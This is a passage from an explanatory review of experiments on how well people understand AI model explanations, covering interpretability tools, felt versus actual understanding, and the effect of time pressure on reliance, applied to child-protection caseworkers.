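Online workers may do badly because they have no training in reading models. Kaur and colleagues tested 119 people with such training, including data scientists, engineers and researchers with an average of more than three years' practice in machine learning. The participants answered five multiple-choice questions about a model that used 1994 American census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

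The control group worked in an ordinary programming notebook. To get an explanation of the model, they had to find or write the code, though they could ask for hints. The other four groups had interpretability tools. Two had static charts, either from SHAP or from a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input and is simple enough to plot in full. The other two had interactive dashboards made by Microsoft and Google.

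| What the group had | People | Average time (minutes) | Correct answers | Reported effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 25 | 19.65 | 59.2% | 4.16 |
| Charts from an additive model | 24 | 3.90 | 44.2% | 3.29 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.63 | 42.4% | 3.49 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.25 | 40.9% | 4.47 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 23 | 4.64 | 41.7% | 4.72 |

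Kaur and colleagues summarise the difference as "17% less accurate", which refers to a gap of about 17 percentage points. People with tools gave nearly 30 per cent fewer correct answers than the control group, getting roughly two out of five right instead of three out of five.

The groups with tools scored poorly on this test, between 40.9 and 44.2 per cent. Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so someone choosing at random would average 40 per cent.

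People with the tools often picked the option that looked most obvious in the chart, rather than choosing at random. The researchers had written some of the wrong options to match what stood out in the charts. One question showed how much each input had contributed to a prediction and asked what the model had predicted. The contributions added up to a high income, but one wrong option was "low income," based on the large negative bar for the intercept, which is the model's starting value before it adds the person's inputs.

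The times are somewhat hard to interpret. In the control group the standard deviation was 17.34 minutes, nearly as large as the average, so some people took far longer than others. Part of the extra time went on coding that the tools had made unnecessary. Kaur and colleagues also acknowledge that it was difficult to record the time people spent exploring before they answered.

The groups with tools had no deadline and received the same $25 gift card whatever they scored, so stopping after four minutes was their choice. The researchers interpret this as satisficing, or settling for a good-enough answer. The study can't show that the shorter time caused the wrong answers. The charts may have misled people directly, or the control group may have learned about the model by writing code and reading the documentation.

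People using the tools got two answers right in four minutes, but guessing would have produced almost as many in a few seconds. The tools' speed therefore does little to justify them, even if a busy person would prefer two right answers in four minutes to three in twenty.

Interactive dashboards did not make people more accurate either. Compared with people who had static charts, those with dashboards reported more effort and used about twice as many hints. People who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were slightly less likely to choose the visually obvious wrong answers, but experience explained little of the difference between people.

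### Knowing what moves the output

Practitioners who had to work for their explanations did better than those who received them ready-made, which suggests that letting people experiment with a model may help them understand it. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 173 online workers and models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. During training, people could rewrite a review and watch the model's prediction and confidence change as they typed. Some also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the model. In a session of about 90 minutes, the average participant saw the model's response to about 225 versions of the reviews.

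One model was linear, meaning that it gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. People usually think such models are easy to understand. Participants who saw the weights as highlights correctly guessed 54.5 per cent of the model's classifications, compared with 53.1 per cent for those who didn't. Random guessing would get about 50 per cent. The other model was BERT, an early neural language model. Participants correctly guessed 57.1 per cent of its classifications without explanations, and between 55.7 and 60.5 per cent with them, depending on which of four kinds of explanation they saw. None of the differences was statistically significant.

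This is consistent with the apartment study, where people predicted the two-feature model well. Both models were linear, but a reader can work out a price from two weights and cannot do the same for a review with a hundred words. Participants here also guessed before seeing each review's highlights, so they had to rely on what they remembered from earlier reviews.

Arora and colleagues found more encouraging results when they asked people to edit a review to lower the model's confidence in its classification. People who could see the linear model's weights lowered it by an average of 21.3 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for people who could not. After the highlights were removed, the average reductions were 8.9 and 5.9 points, and the evidence for a lasting benefit was borderline.

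For BERT, two popular attribution methods gave no lasting benefit. The most useful explanation combined highlights with a list of the 20 words most typical of each class, both taken from a simple linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT, rather than from BERT itself. In the test without explanations, people who had trained with these aids reversed BERT's classification of 31.6 per cent of reviews, compared with 12.4 per cent for people who had trained without any.

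People can evidently learn a few factors that raise or lower an output without being able to predict the output itself, which requires adding up all the factors. Caseworkers already have the score, so knowing a few factors may be more useful to them than being able to predict it. For example, it helps to know that the score would fall if two of the four referrals turned out to be duplicates.

### Length, new terms and format

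If people struggle with long explanations, it matters what makes them long. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested different kinds of complexity using rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, a subject nobody knows about beforehand. They told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed.

Each extra line in the rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each extra concept, meaning a combination of conditions that the rules use repeatedly, added about six seconds. People took roughly 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules gave such a combination its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. In a child-protection office, the equivalent would be a panel that defines "unstable household" at the top and uses the term in several rules below.

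None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because people tried to be accurate and took the time they needed. The participants were also unusually capable, since the researchers kept only 367 of the 900 people they recruited and excluded most of the others for failing the practice questions.

At six seconds per concept, four additional concepts would take a caseworker 24 seconds longer per referral, or 16 minutes over forty referrals.

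Spoken explanations may be easier to understand than written ones. Schmude and colleagues used a flowchart to explain the Austrian employment algorithm to 30 people. Ten read comments on it, ten talked it through with a researcher, and ten clicked through an interactive version. All 30 then had to explain how the algorithm would treat some example job-seekers, without looking at the flowchart again.

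The people who read the comments had the most trouble understanding the algorithm, and several complained about the amount of text. One of them, a car mechanic, said, "I find it easier when someone explains something to me." People who had talked to the researcher said more about the algorithm afterwards and related it more often to their own lives. But this was a small interview study, and the conversation group included three of the five employment professionals and most of the job-seekers, all of whom had personal reasons to say more. A conversation also takes a second person's time.

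People in all three groups had trouble remembering what they had learned, especially those with less formal education. This matters for caseworkers, who have to remember their training on the risk model months later.

### Tests in which people did learn from explanations

Some recent results are more positive. Rawshan and colleagues found that people who had learned a decision tree were better at predicting an AI's answers when they could see the tree. Accuracy rose for mushrooms, and for wines it rose from 63.9 per cent with the tree hidden to 74.8 per cent with it visible.

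For wines, people who had to work from memory were right 72.3 per cent of the time if they had learned weights, against 63.9 per cent if they had learned the tree. For mushrooms, where the inputs combine in less regular ways, people who could see the explanation did better with the tree (78.7 per cent) than with weights (65.6 per cent). A designer therefore needs to know both how the model behaves and whether users will be able to see the explanation when they need it.

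The same people found it harder to say what would change the AI's answer, which is the kind of question a rejected borrower asks a loan officer. They had to alter one property of a wine so that the AI would classify it differently, and succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time if they had learned weights and 26.8 per cent if they had learned the tree.

Baer and colleagues asked people to predict how an AI would classify jagged curves, and how well they learned to do this depended on how accurate the heatmaps were. When the heatmap marked exactly the right stretch of the curve, people's predictions were correct 69 per cent of the time on average, and the group did better than chance by the seventh practice round. When the heatmap overlapped the right stretch by 85 per cent, 62.5 per cent of predictions were correct, too close to 69 for the researchers to say whether the small inaccuracy mattered.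 At 70 per cent overlap, 54.4 per cent were correct, barely better than guessing.

The average of 69 per cent combines people who did very well with people who were still guessing. Poorer heatmaps mainly reduced the number who did well. At 70 per cent overlap, nobody predicted more than three-quarters of the classifications correctly. A caseworker cannot tell how accurate a real attribution is.

Both experiments tested people under conditions that are rare at work. There were two possible answers, and the researchers told participants during practice what the AI had decided. The curves contained a single pattern to find. The wines and mushrooms had six properties each, while the Colorado model has 461 inputs.

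### Reading a language model's reasoning

An explanation in ordinary sentences might avoid these difficulties, since people don't have to learn to read a chart or a tree. One way to test such an explanation is counterfactual simulation, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes as predicting what a model will do with a changed input after seeing the original input, output and explanation. Mayne and colleagues used a similar test, but had language models make the predictions.

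Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people understand the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. They used two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new version meant something different, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one. They then asked 80 graduates whose first language was English to pick which of four earlier sentences a later sentence depended on.

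One problem was about a man called James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. In its working, the model repeated these facts, remarked that it would break the problem down step by step, and a little later wrote that each sprint is 60 metres. When the researchers removed the earlier sentence that gives the distance, the model still wrote that each sprint is 60 metres. It wrote something else only when they removed the remark about breaking the problem down, which looks like filler. Most readers would guess that the statement depends on the sentence that gives the distance.

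Participants answered correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They had about an hour for 50 questions and could earn a bonus for a high score. Neither education nor experience with AI made a noticeable difference. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

The test is strict. The problems were simple school mathematics, and the models solved all of them. A reader could have checked the multiplication and confirmed the answer without knowing which sentence had led to which. As Fok and Weld argue, confirming the answer may be all a person needs for a single decision. But readers could not use the text to reconstruct how the model had arrived at its answer, which matters to someone who wants to know whether the model relied on a family's religion or postcode.

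### What a deadline could change

None of these studies compared people who had more time with people who had less. Arora and colleagues limited each edit to three minutes, but the limit was the same for everyone.

People in a hurry will probably also fail at tasks that others fail without a time limit. If paid participants with no deadline cannot predict a model from eight visible weights, or trace the reasoning in a page of text, a caseworker with eight minutes for the whole referral is unlikely to do either.

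Successes are less certain to carry over. The people Lage and colleagues tested coped with additional concepts by taking longer. A reader who has to stop 24 seconds early can't do that and must guess or leave part of the explanation unread, so added complexity may lead to wrong answers. Lage and colleagues did not test this, but if it is true, an explanation could pass a comprehension test and then fail in an office.

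Practice could have the opposite effect. Most participants used an unfamiliar model for about an hour, while a caseworker may see the same panel every day for years. In the pilot by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people seemed to learn two weights after seeing a few apartments. Someone who knows a model's main tendencies no longer needs to read them off the screen, but this familiarity will help less in the rare case that the model gets badly wrong.

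It is also unclear whether time pressure would ease or worsen information overload. The weights can only distract people who look at them. A hurried person might ignore them and notice the three bathrooms, or ignore both and accept the model's price.

More time might not solve the problem either. Kaur and colleagues set no time limit for the practitioners they tested, and those with tools spent about four minutes on the questions. An office that doubles the time for each referral can't assume that caseworkers will spend any of the extra time on the panel.

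## What people believe they have understood

People who feel they understand an explanation have little reason to keep reading it, and that feeling often comes early. To show this, psychologists ask people to rate how well they understand something, such as how a bicycle works, then have them explain it in detail and rate themselves again. The second rating is usually lower. Rozenblit and Keil, who described this effect in 2002, called it the illusion of explanatory depth.

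Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise why this illusion arises. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen, and most have little practice in explaining things. They also mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work together. The illusion is weaker for plain facts, because anyone who tries to name a capital city finds out at once whether they can. It is less clear what a full explanation of a risk model would contain, so a caseworker who can list "earlier referrals" and "age of the child" may feel they know how the model works.

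Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people who used SHAP scores. Participants played private lenders on an invented lending site and studied 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Shading showed how much each of seven inputs had raised or lowered the prediction. A moderator took 40 people through the study, and another 107 did it online. After the researchers tested their understanding, participants felt they understood the model less well than they had thought.

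The model combined the votes of 100 decision trees, which nobody could have reconstructed from 16 cases. Chromik and colleagues suspected that SHAP made it look simpler than it was, because a single score for each input doesn't show how that input's effect depends on the others. A lender might see that a clean credit record lowered the risk in three cases and assume that it always lowers it by about the same amount.

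The size of the drop is a poor measure of how little someone knew. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered experiments in which explaining one thing made people less sure they understood other things. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. Some of the drop may therefore reflect general modesty. The first rating could be too high and the second too low, and only a test of what people can do would show which is more accurate.

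### Judges and algorithms

In 2013 an American named Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years, partly because an algorithm had assessed him as likely to reoffend. Loomis appealed because the algorithm was proprietary and he could not find out how it had assessed him. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) point out that judges, recruiters and doctors often don't explain their judgements either, yet people seem less troubled by this. They suggest this is partly because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

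Three experiments, each with about 400 online workers, measured how well people believed they understood decisions made by a human or an algorithm. Each participant considered one kind of decision, made by one or the other. Half rated their understanding from 1 to 7 straight away, and the other half had to explain the decision process first.

| Who decides | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
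|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing the same risk | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing the same interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reading scans | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading the same scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Explaining lowered the ratings in every case, by 1.75 to 2.18 points for humans and 0.56 to 1.21 points for algorithms. That difference accounts for roughly 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in ratings, so it is small compared with the differences between individuals.

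Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that the judge does the same. They tested this with another 400 participants, telling some that ordinary people are good at judging who will reoffend and the rest that ordinary people are bad at it. In the first group, having to explain the decision process lowered people's ratings of their own understanding by 1.38 points for a judge and 0.72 for an algorithm (d = 0.38, a fairly small effect). In the second group, the drops were 0.48 for a judge and 0.91 for an algorithm, a difference that was not statistically significant. After explaining, all four sets of ratings averaged between 3.08 and 3.29, so the extra confidence about the judge in the first group disappeared once people had to explain what a judge does.

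Another experiment, with 400 people, produced a similar result for radiologists. Explaining lowered people's ratings of their own understanding by 1.06 points, but by only 0.36 points among those who had first thought about how they differed from a radiologist.

The participants were members of the public, and most had presumably never done the work they were rating. Caseworkers know a good deal about how their colleagues decide, so their confidence may be better founded. But a caseworker who finds the score of 17 opaque and a colleague's hunch clear may still be holding the two to different standards.

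### The link that nobody opens

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people gained a false sense of understanding an algorithm merely from believing they could get an explanation of it, even if they never read the explanation. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of empowerment. This false sense of understanding could lead people to rely on the algorithm's output without good reason.

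Suppose the caseworker's screen has a link labeled "Why 17?" beside the score. If seeing the link is enough to make the caseworker feel informed, they will expect to learn little from clicking it, and may also follow the score more readily. Access would then increase overreliance even if caseworkers never read the explanation, which is the opposite of what disclosure rules intend.

This is a reason to worry about professionals, but it isn't evidence about them, because Ostinelli and colleagues wrote about consumers. The effect also depended on the target of the explanation and on whether people thought it would help them use the algorithm more effectively. A caseworker who has already decided that the panel is useless is presumably less likely to feel empowered by it.

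### A paragraph beside the chart

Explanations that people do read can also raise their confidence. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 online participants seven charts used to explain models, on subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once beside a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model. After each viewing, they rated two statements from 1 to 5, "I understand how the model works" and one about trust in the prediction.

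The text raised the average rating for understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and for trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Those gains equal 0.47 and 0.39 standard deviations of the changes in individual participants' ratings. Ratings for understanding rose for all seven charts, and people who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention and honesty check, but they gained about as much as the full group.

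None of this shows that anyone understood the models better. Participants never had to predict an output, spot an error or answer a factual question about a chart. They may have learned something, or a clear paragraph may only have made them feel that they had. A text that misdescribed the chart might have raised the ratings just as much, but the researchers did not test one. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure people's mental models objectively.

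Some of the text was also closer to a recommendation than an explanation. The researchers had told the language model to mention improvements in accuracy where it could, so the text about the circuit board ended by stating that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy, which weights good and faulty boards equally, from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. That is a reason to trust the heatmap, but it doesn't explain how the model works. Even so, felt understanding rose most for this chart, by 0.53 points.

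Nearly all of the increase in trust went together with the increase in felt understanding. The study did not vary felt understanding separately, so it cannot show that felt understanding caused the increase in trust. If it did, a text that creates an illusion of understanding would also make people trust wrong predictions.

It is also unclear how carefully participants read the text. The circuit-board text is about 200 words long and takes close to a minute to read, but participants spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages with text, a difference that was not statistically significant. The text may have saved them time on the chart, or many of them may have skimmed it.

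Studies that measure both how well people think they understand an algorithm and how well they actually do often find a gap. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with jagged curves, people's ratings of their own understanding tracked their ability to predict the AI only when the heatmaps were fully accurate. An office seldom knows how accurate its attributions are, so it cannot tell whether its staff's ratings reflect actual understanding. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes a similar gap for counterfactuals that give a single value, such as "with one referral the score would be 8". People consistently say that these help them understand a model, but several experiments found no improvement in what they could do.

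### Choosing between two explanations

An office choosing between two displays might ask staff which they prefer, or test which better helps them predict the model's output. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that either method can fail to identify the display that helps people catch errors.

Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients, and it was right three times in four. Explanations either showed four plates that the AI treated as similar or listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, a simulation task, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. In the second, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and made their own decision about the food.

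| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding for themselves** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

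People who had to predict the AI's answer trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar plates, while people who had to decide for themselves trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, the ingredients left them deciding no better than chance. They rated their understanding about equally with both explanations, and neither these ratings nor the simulation scores reflected the 15-point gap.

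Buçinca and colleagues argue that a simulation task forces people to pay attention to the explanation, whereas someone making a real decision can ignore it. So a caseworker who does well on a training quiz about the panel may barely look at it at work.

Each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation and had little at stake, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Compared with 19 people who saw recommendations alone, people with explanations rated their understanding higher (3.84 against 3.67) and made more correct decisions (74 per cent against 68). Choosing by the ratings would therefore have led to the right decision about whether to give explanations, but the wrong one about which kind to use for catching errors.

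Interviews may not solve the problem. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, the reverse of the online result. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder. Staff who discuss a panel in a meeting also give it more attention than they would in their daily work.

Ratings are also easy to manipulate. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when its explanations were misleading than when they truthfully revealed the bias.

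### What people would pay

Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested how much people value an explanation by charging them for it. Participants had to predict whether a borrower had repaid a loan. The borrower had been out of work for two years, and an AI had labelled them high risk. Participants could bid for an explanation that named the main reason for the label. The plan Chan preregistered in *Value of AI Explanations* (2025) called for 1,000 participants and a form of bidding designed to reveal the most each person would pay.

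After the first bid, participants received a private note saying that the borrower had spent the two years on a training course, and then bid again. The note makes the explanation more useful. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 70 per cent of borrowers with a high-risk label default. Without the note, a participant should predict default whatever reason the explanation gives, so the explanation does not help. With the note, suppose the risk is only 20 per cent if the gap in employment caused the label, but still 70 per cent if something else did. If both causes are equally likely, the average risk is 45 per cent, so a participant without the explanation should predict repayment and will be right 55 per cent of the time. A participant with the explanation can predict repayment in the first case and default in the second, and will be right 75 per cent of the time.

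Participants' bids fell by 25.6 per cent after the note, when they should have risen, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. They rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when the researchers guided participants through the logic. Because the note always came before the second bid, waning interest could explain some of the fall, but not why guidance reversed it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, concludes that people undervalue explanations because they fail to reason through what each possible answer would mean for them.

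A caseworker who knows that all four referrals came from a feuding neighbour is in the same position. That knowledge matters only if the referrals raised the score, which the panel would show. This caseworker has especially good reason to look at the panel, but may feel that they already know enough.

People sometimes choose not to see an explanation. In Chan's main experiment, participants decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real $10,000 loan. About 80 per cent chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45 per cent chose to see explanations. People whose bonus depended on repayment were especially likely to avoid explanations that might reveal the role of race or gender. That difference almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. Short, clear explanations would not help these people much, since they were avoiding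 what the explanation might tell them.

### What ratings are good for

Acceptance is a matter of opinion, so it makes sense to measure it by asking people. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, found that explanations reliably made people more willing to accept algorithms, mainly by improving their attitudes towards the systems, though worries about privacy persisted. This finding doesn't establish whether people should accept a particular system.

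Ratings can also show how burdensome an explanation feels, which a test score may not. The people who predicted the AI's decisions about food did equally well with both explanations, but 61 per cent said the ingredients took more thought. A busy person probably decides whether to open a panel by how much work it seems to be, so it is useful to know that people find it tiring, even if they have misunderstood it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and follow its recommendations.

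To find out how well its caseworkers understand the model, an office could ask them to explain a recent score before they rate their own understanding. They would probably rate themselves lower than they would have without explaining it, and a trainer could learn more from the explanations than from the ratings.

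## Experiments that limit or measure time

A caseworker who can explain a score in a training session may not be able to do so when referrals are waiting. To study the effect of time pressure, some researchers have limited how long people have to make a decision with an AI's help. Others have let people move on when they choose and recorded how long they spend on an explanation. Few have varied both the time available and the explanation, so the evidence is better on how hurried people treat an AI's advice than on how much explanations help them.

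### Prescribing medicine to aliens

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, adapted the alien puzzles that Lage and colleagues had used. Online participants played a doctor who had to choose one medicine for each alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. One alien, for example, is thirsty and has migraine, bloating, vomiting and brain fog. According to the rules, brain fog causes low blood pressure, and tranquillisers suit an alien with low blood pressure, migraine, thirst and bloating. Vitamins would also work, but they treat only three of the symptoms, while tranquillisers treat four. The best medicine earned one point, a second-best medicine half a point and a wrong medicine nothing.

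An AI recommended a medicine and gave one reason, such as the alien's low blood pressure. It recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some participants saw the recommendation and the reason along with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw both and could change their answer. A third group had no AI, and a fourth got a random mixture of these arrangements. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people followed.

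In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. One timer counted down the shift, and another counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. The 60-second timer turned red at zero, but people could carry on. Those who saw the advice first followed 51 per cent of the poor recommendations without the timers and 56 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

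The shifts without timers were a poor comparison because people who had already worked with a timer kept up much the same pace without one. Similarly, office staff who learn to hurry through a backlog might keep hurrying after they clear it.

In the second experiment, 316 people therefore worked a single shift of 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none.

| When people saw the advice | Timers | Seconds per alien | Average score (0 to 1) | Poor advice followed |
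|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| Never | Yes | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| Before answering | No | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| Before answering | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

This time the timers clearly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice first, from 41 to 59 per cent (p = 0.008). Yet their average score hardly fell, and under time pressure all the groups that had the AI's help had similar average scores, regardless of when they saw the advice.

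People followed poor advice much more often, but their average score fell only slightly. The AI's advice was poor in only 40 per cent of puzzles, so the rise of 18 percentage points affected about 7 puzzles in 100. If people chose a second-best medicine instead of the best one in all of those, the average score would drop by about 0.036, close to the actual drop of 0.03. Swaroop and colleagues point out that people could easily confirm that a second-best medicine worked, and so accept it without discovering that another was better. A caseworker might likewise confirm that a family has had four referrals, accept the advice to investigate, and never consider that an offer of help would suit the family better.

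Hurrying also increased the total score. At 41 seconds per alien, a person gets through about 29 in 20 minutes, compared with 16 at 76 seconds. Multiplying by the average scores gives roughly 22 points instead of 12. If only the total mattered, following the AI quickly would make sense. In child protection, though, making more correct decisions does not help a family harmed by a wrong one.

### Answering before seeing the advice

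People who see the advice first can save time by adopting it or just checking it. People who have to answer first save no work, because they must solve the whole puzzle alone, then read the recommendation and its reason, and then decide whether to change their answer.

In the second experiment, having to answer before seeing the advice made little difference to how long people took without timers (79 seconds against 76), presumably because those who saw the advice first worked through most of the puzzle anyway. With timers, people who saw the advice first took 41 seconds, while those who had to answer first took 55. The people who answered first showed less overreliance (44 per cent against 59, p = 0.04) but no clear gain in score, perhaps because people who have already worked out an answer pay less attention to good advice as well as bad.

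Some people seem to benefit more than others from having to answer before they see the advice. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into a more reliant and a less reliant half, according to how much of the poor advice they followed, and found that a person's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in for the last ten. In the group that got a mixture of arrangements, the more reliant half scored 55 per cent on hard puzzles under time pressure when they saw the advice first and 70 per cent when they had to answer first. The less reliant half scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. This was an exploratory analysis of one group, so the 15-point gain needs further research before it could justify redesigning an office's software.

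Neither experiment can isolate the effect of the explanation, because participants always saw the recommendation and the reason together. They may have followed poor advice because the reason sounded right or without reading it, and the results would be the same in either case. Swaroop and colleagues ask whether a recommendation alone would have had similar effects. Their explanations were also unusually easy to check, since each named a symptom that participants could look up in the on-screen rules, whereas ten SHAP bars would take longer to check.

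### Pathologists with ten seconds

Professionals working in their own field might cope better with time pressure than online workers facing an unfamiliar puzzle. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues tested this with 28 pathology experts in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). Each expert looked at 20 images of stained tissue and estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour DNA. Pathologists normally estimate it by eye because counting the cells takes too long.

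The experts first estimated the images alone. After a two-week break, they estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate beside them. For half of the images in each round, a bar counted down ten seconds. The image blurred when three-quarters of the time had gone, but the experts could still answer after the countdown ended.

The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. The countdown also made the experts rely on the AI more. Their average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 (p < 0.01) on a measure much like the weight of advice in the apartment-price study, where 1 means adopting the AI's estimate.

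To count harmful changes, the researchers used a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true figure. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone became wrong after seeing wrong advice. In another 29, the advice corrected a mistake. By this measure, advice introduced slightly more errors than it removed, even though it made the average estimate more accurate.

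Of the 38 harmful changes, 19 happened under the countdown, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. It did seem to make them worse, as the average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. But the errors varied so widely (standard deviations of 21 and 17 points) that the gap between two sets of 19 could easily be chance. Rosbach and colleagues did not test these differences for significance.

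The 7 per cent is a share of all the assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the experts must have accepted a larger share of the wrong advice. But pathologists' estimates of tumour cells are known to be inconsistent, and some of the 38 might have changed over two weeks without any AI.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, describes the explanation that appeared on the screen. Beside its estimate, the AI showed two example cells, the one it had most confidently classified as tumour and the one it had most confidently classified as healthy. A switch put a coloured dot on every cell the AI had counted, rust red for tumour cells and teal for the rest. In principle, an expert could use the dots to see where the AI had miscounted. Everyone who saw the AI's estimate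 also had the explanation, so, as in the experiment with the aliens, nobody can tell what the explanation added.

The companion paper also reports a less expected result. Experts whose first estimate was wrong gave the AI more weight when it erred in the same direction than when it was far from their own view. The countdown weakened this tendency, even though hurried experts relied on the AI more.

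*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a longer analysis of the data, found that experts with more years of practice relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. It also reports that earlier research on time pressure is divided, with some experiments finding more reliance on automation under a time limit and others less. A countdown may also be a poor substitute for the pressure pathologists face at work, which, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, comes from the number of specimens waiting and not from a time limit on each one. A pathologist with many slides to read can spend a minute on a difficult one and make up the time on the easy ones.

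### More time to reconsider

If hurried people stay too close to an AI's answer, giving them more time should help them move away from it. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 47 online workers who predicted whether school students would pass or fail a class. An AI gave them its own prediction without an explanation. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85 per cent accurate, then reversed some of its correct predictions on cases where participants had learned enough to recognise the error.

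Each person had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, with the limit set by block. People rejected the reversed predictions 48 per cent of the time with 10 seconds and 67 per cent of the time with 25 seconds. Each extra second raised the rejection rate by an estimated one percentage point or so, with a wide margin of error (0.1 to 1.8 points). On the remaining cases, people disagreed with the AI only about a tenth of the time, however long they had. Extra time therefore helped when people had some knowledge of their own to check the advice against.

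Participants could not go on to the next case until the time ran out. This better isolates the effect of time, but people at work can stop early, as the practitioners in Kaur and colleagues' study did.

Rastogi and colleagues also worked out how best to divide limited time among cases. Under certain assumptions, people should spend the minimum on cases where the AI is confident and all the remaining time on cases where it is not. Suppose a caseworker has an average of ten minutes per referral and the AI is unsure about one referral in three. The caseworker could keep to that average by spending six minutes on each confident referral and 18 on each unsure one.

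One assumption is that spending longer on a case where the AI is confident never improves the decision. This may be roughly true if the AI is usually right when it is confident, but a model that counts four referrals from a feuding neighbour as four separate warnings could be very confident and wrong. The researchers therefore recommend keeping some minimum time.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave people 25 seconds for cases where the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for the others. Overall accuracy was about the same as when they divided the time evenly or at random. But when they also told people how confident the AI was, which explained the extra time, people were better at rejecting low-confidence advice that was wrong. Knowing which cases need attention seems to matter at least as much as having the time. This fits the effect of the red warning in the apartment-price experiments,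 though neither the warning nor the confidence message explained how the model worked.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to look at a problem before giving a first answer from the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task. With longer to reconsider, people were more likely to follow the AI. This seems at first to contradict Rastogi and colleagues, who found that extra time made people follow wrong advice less.

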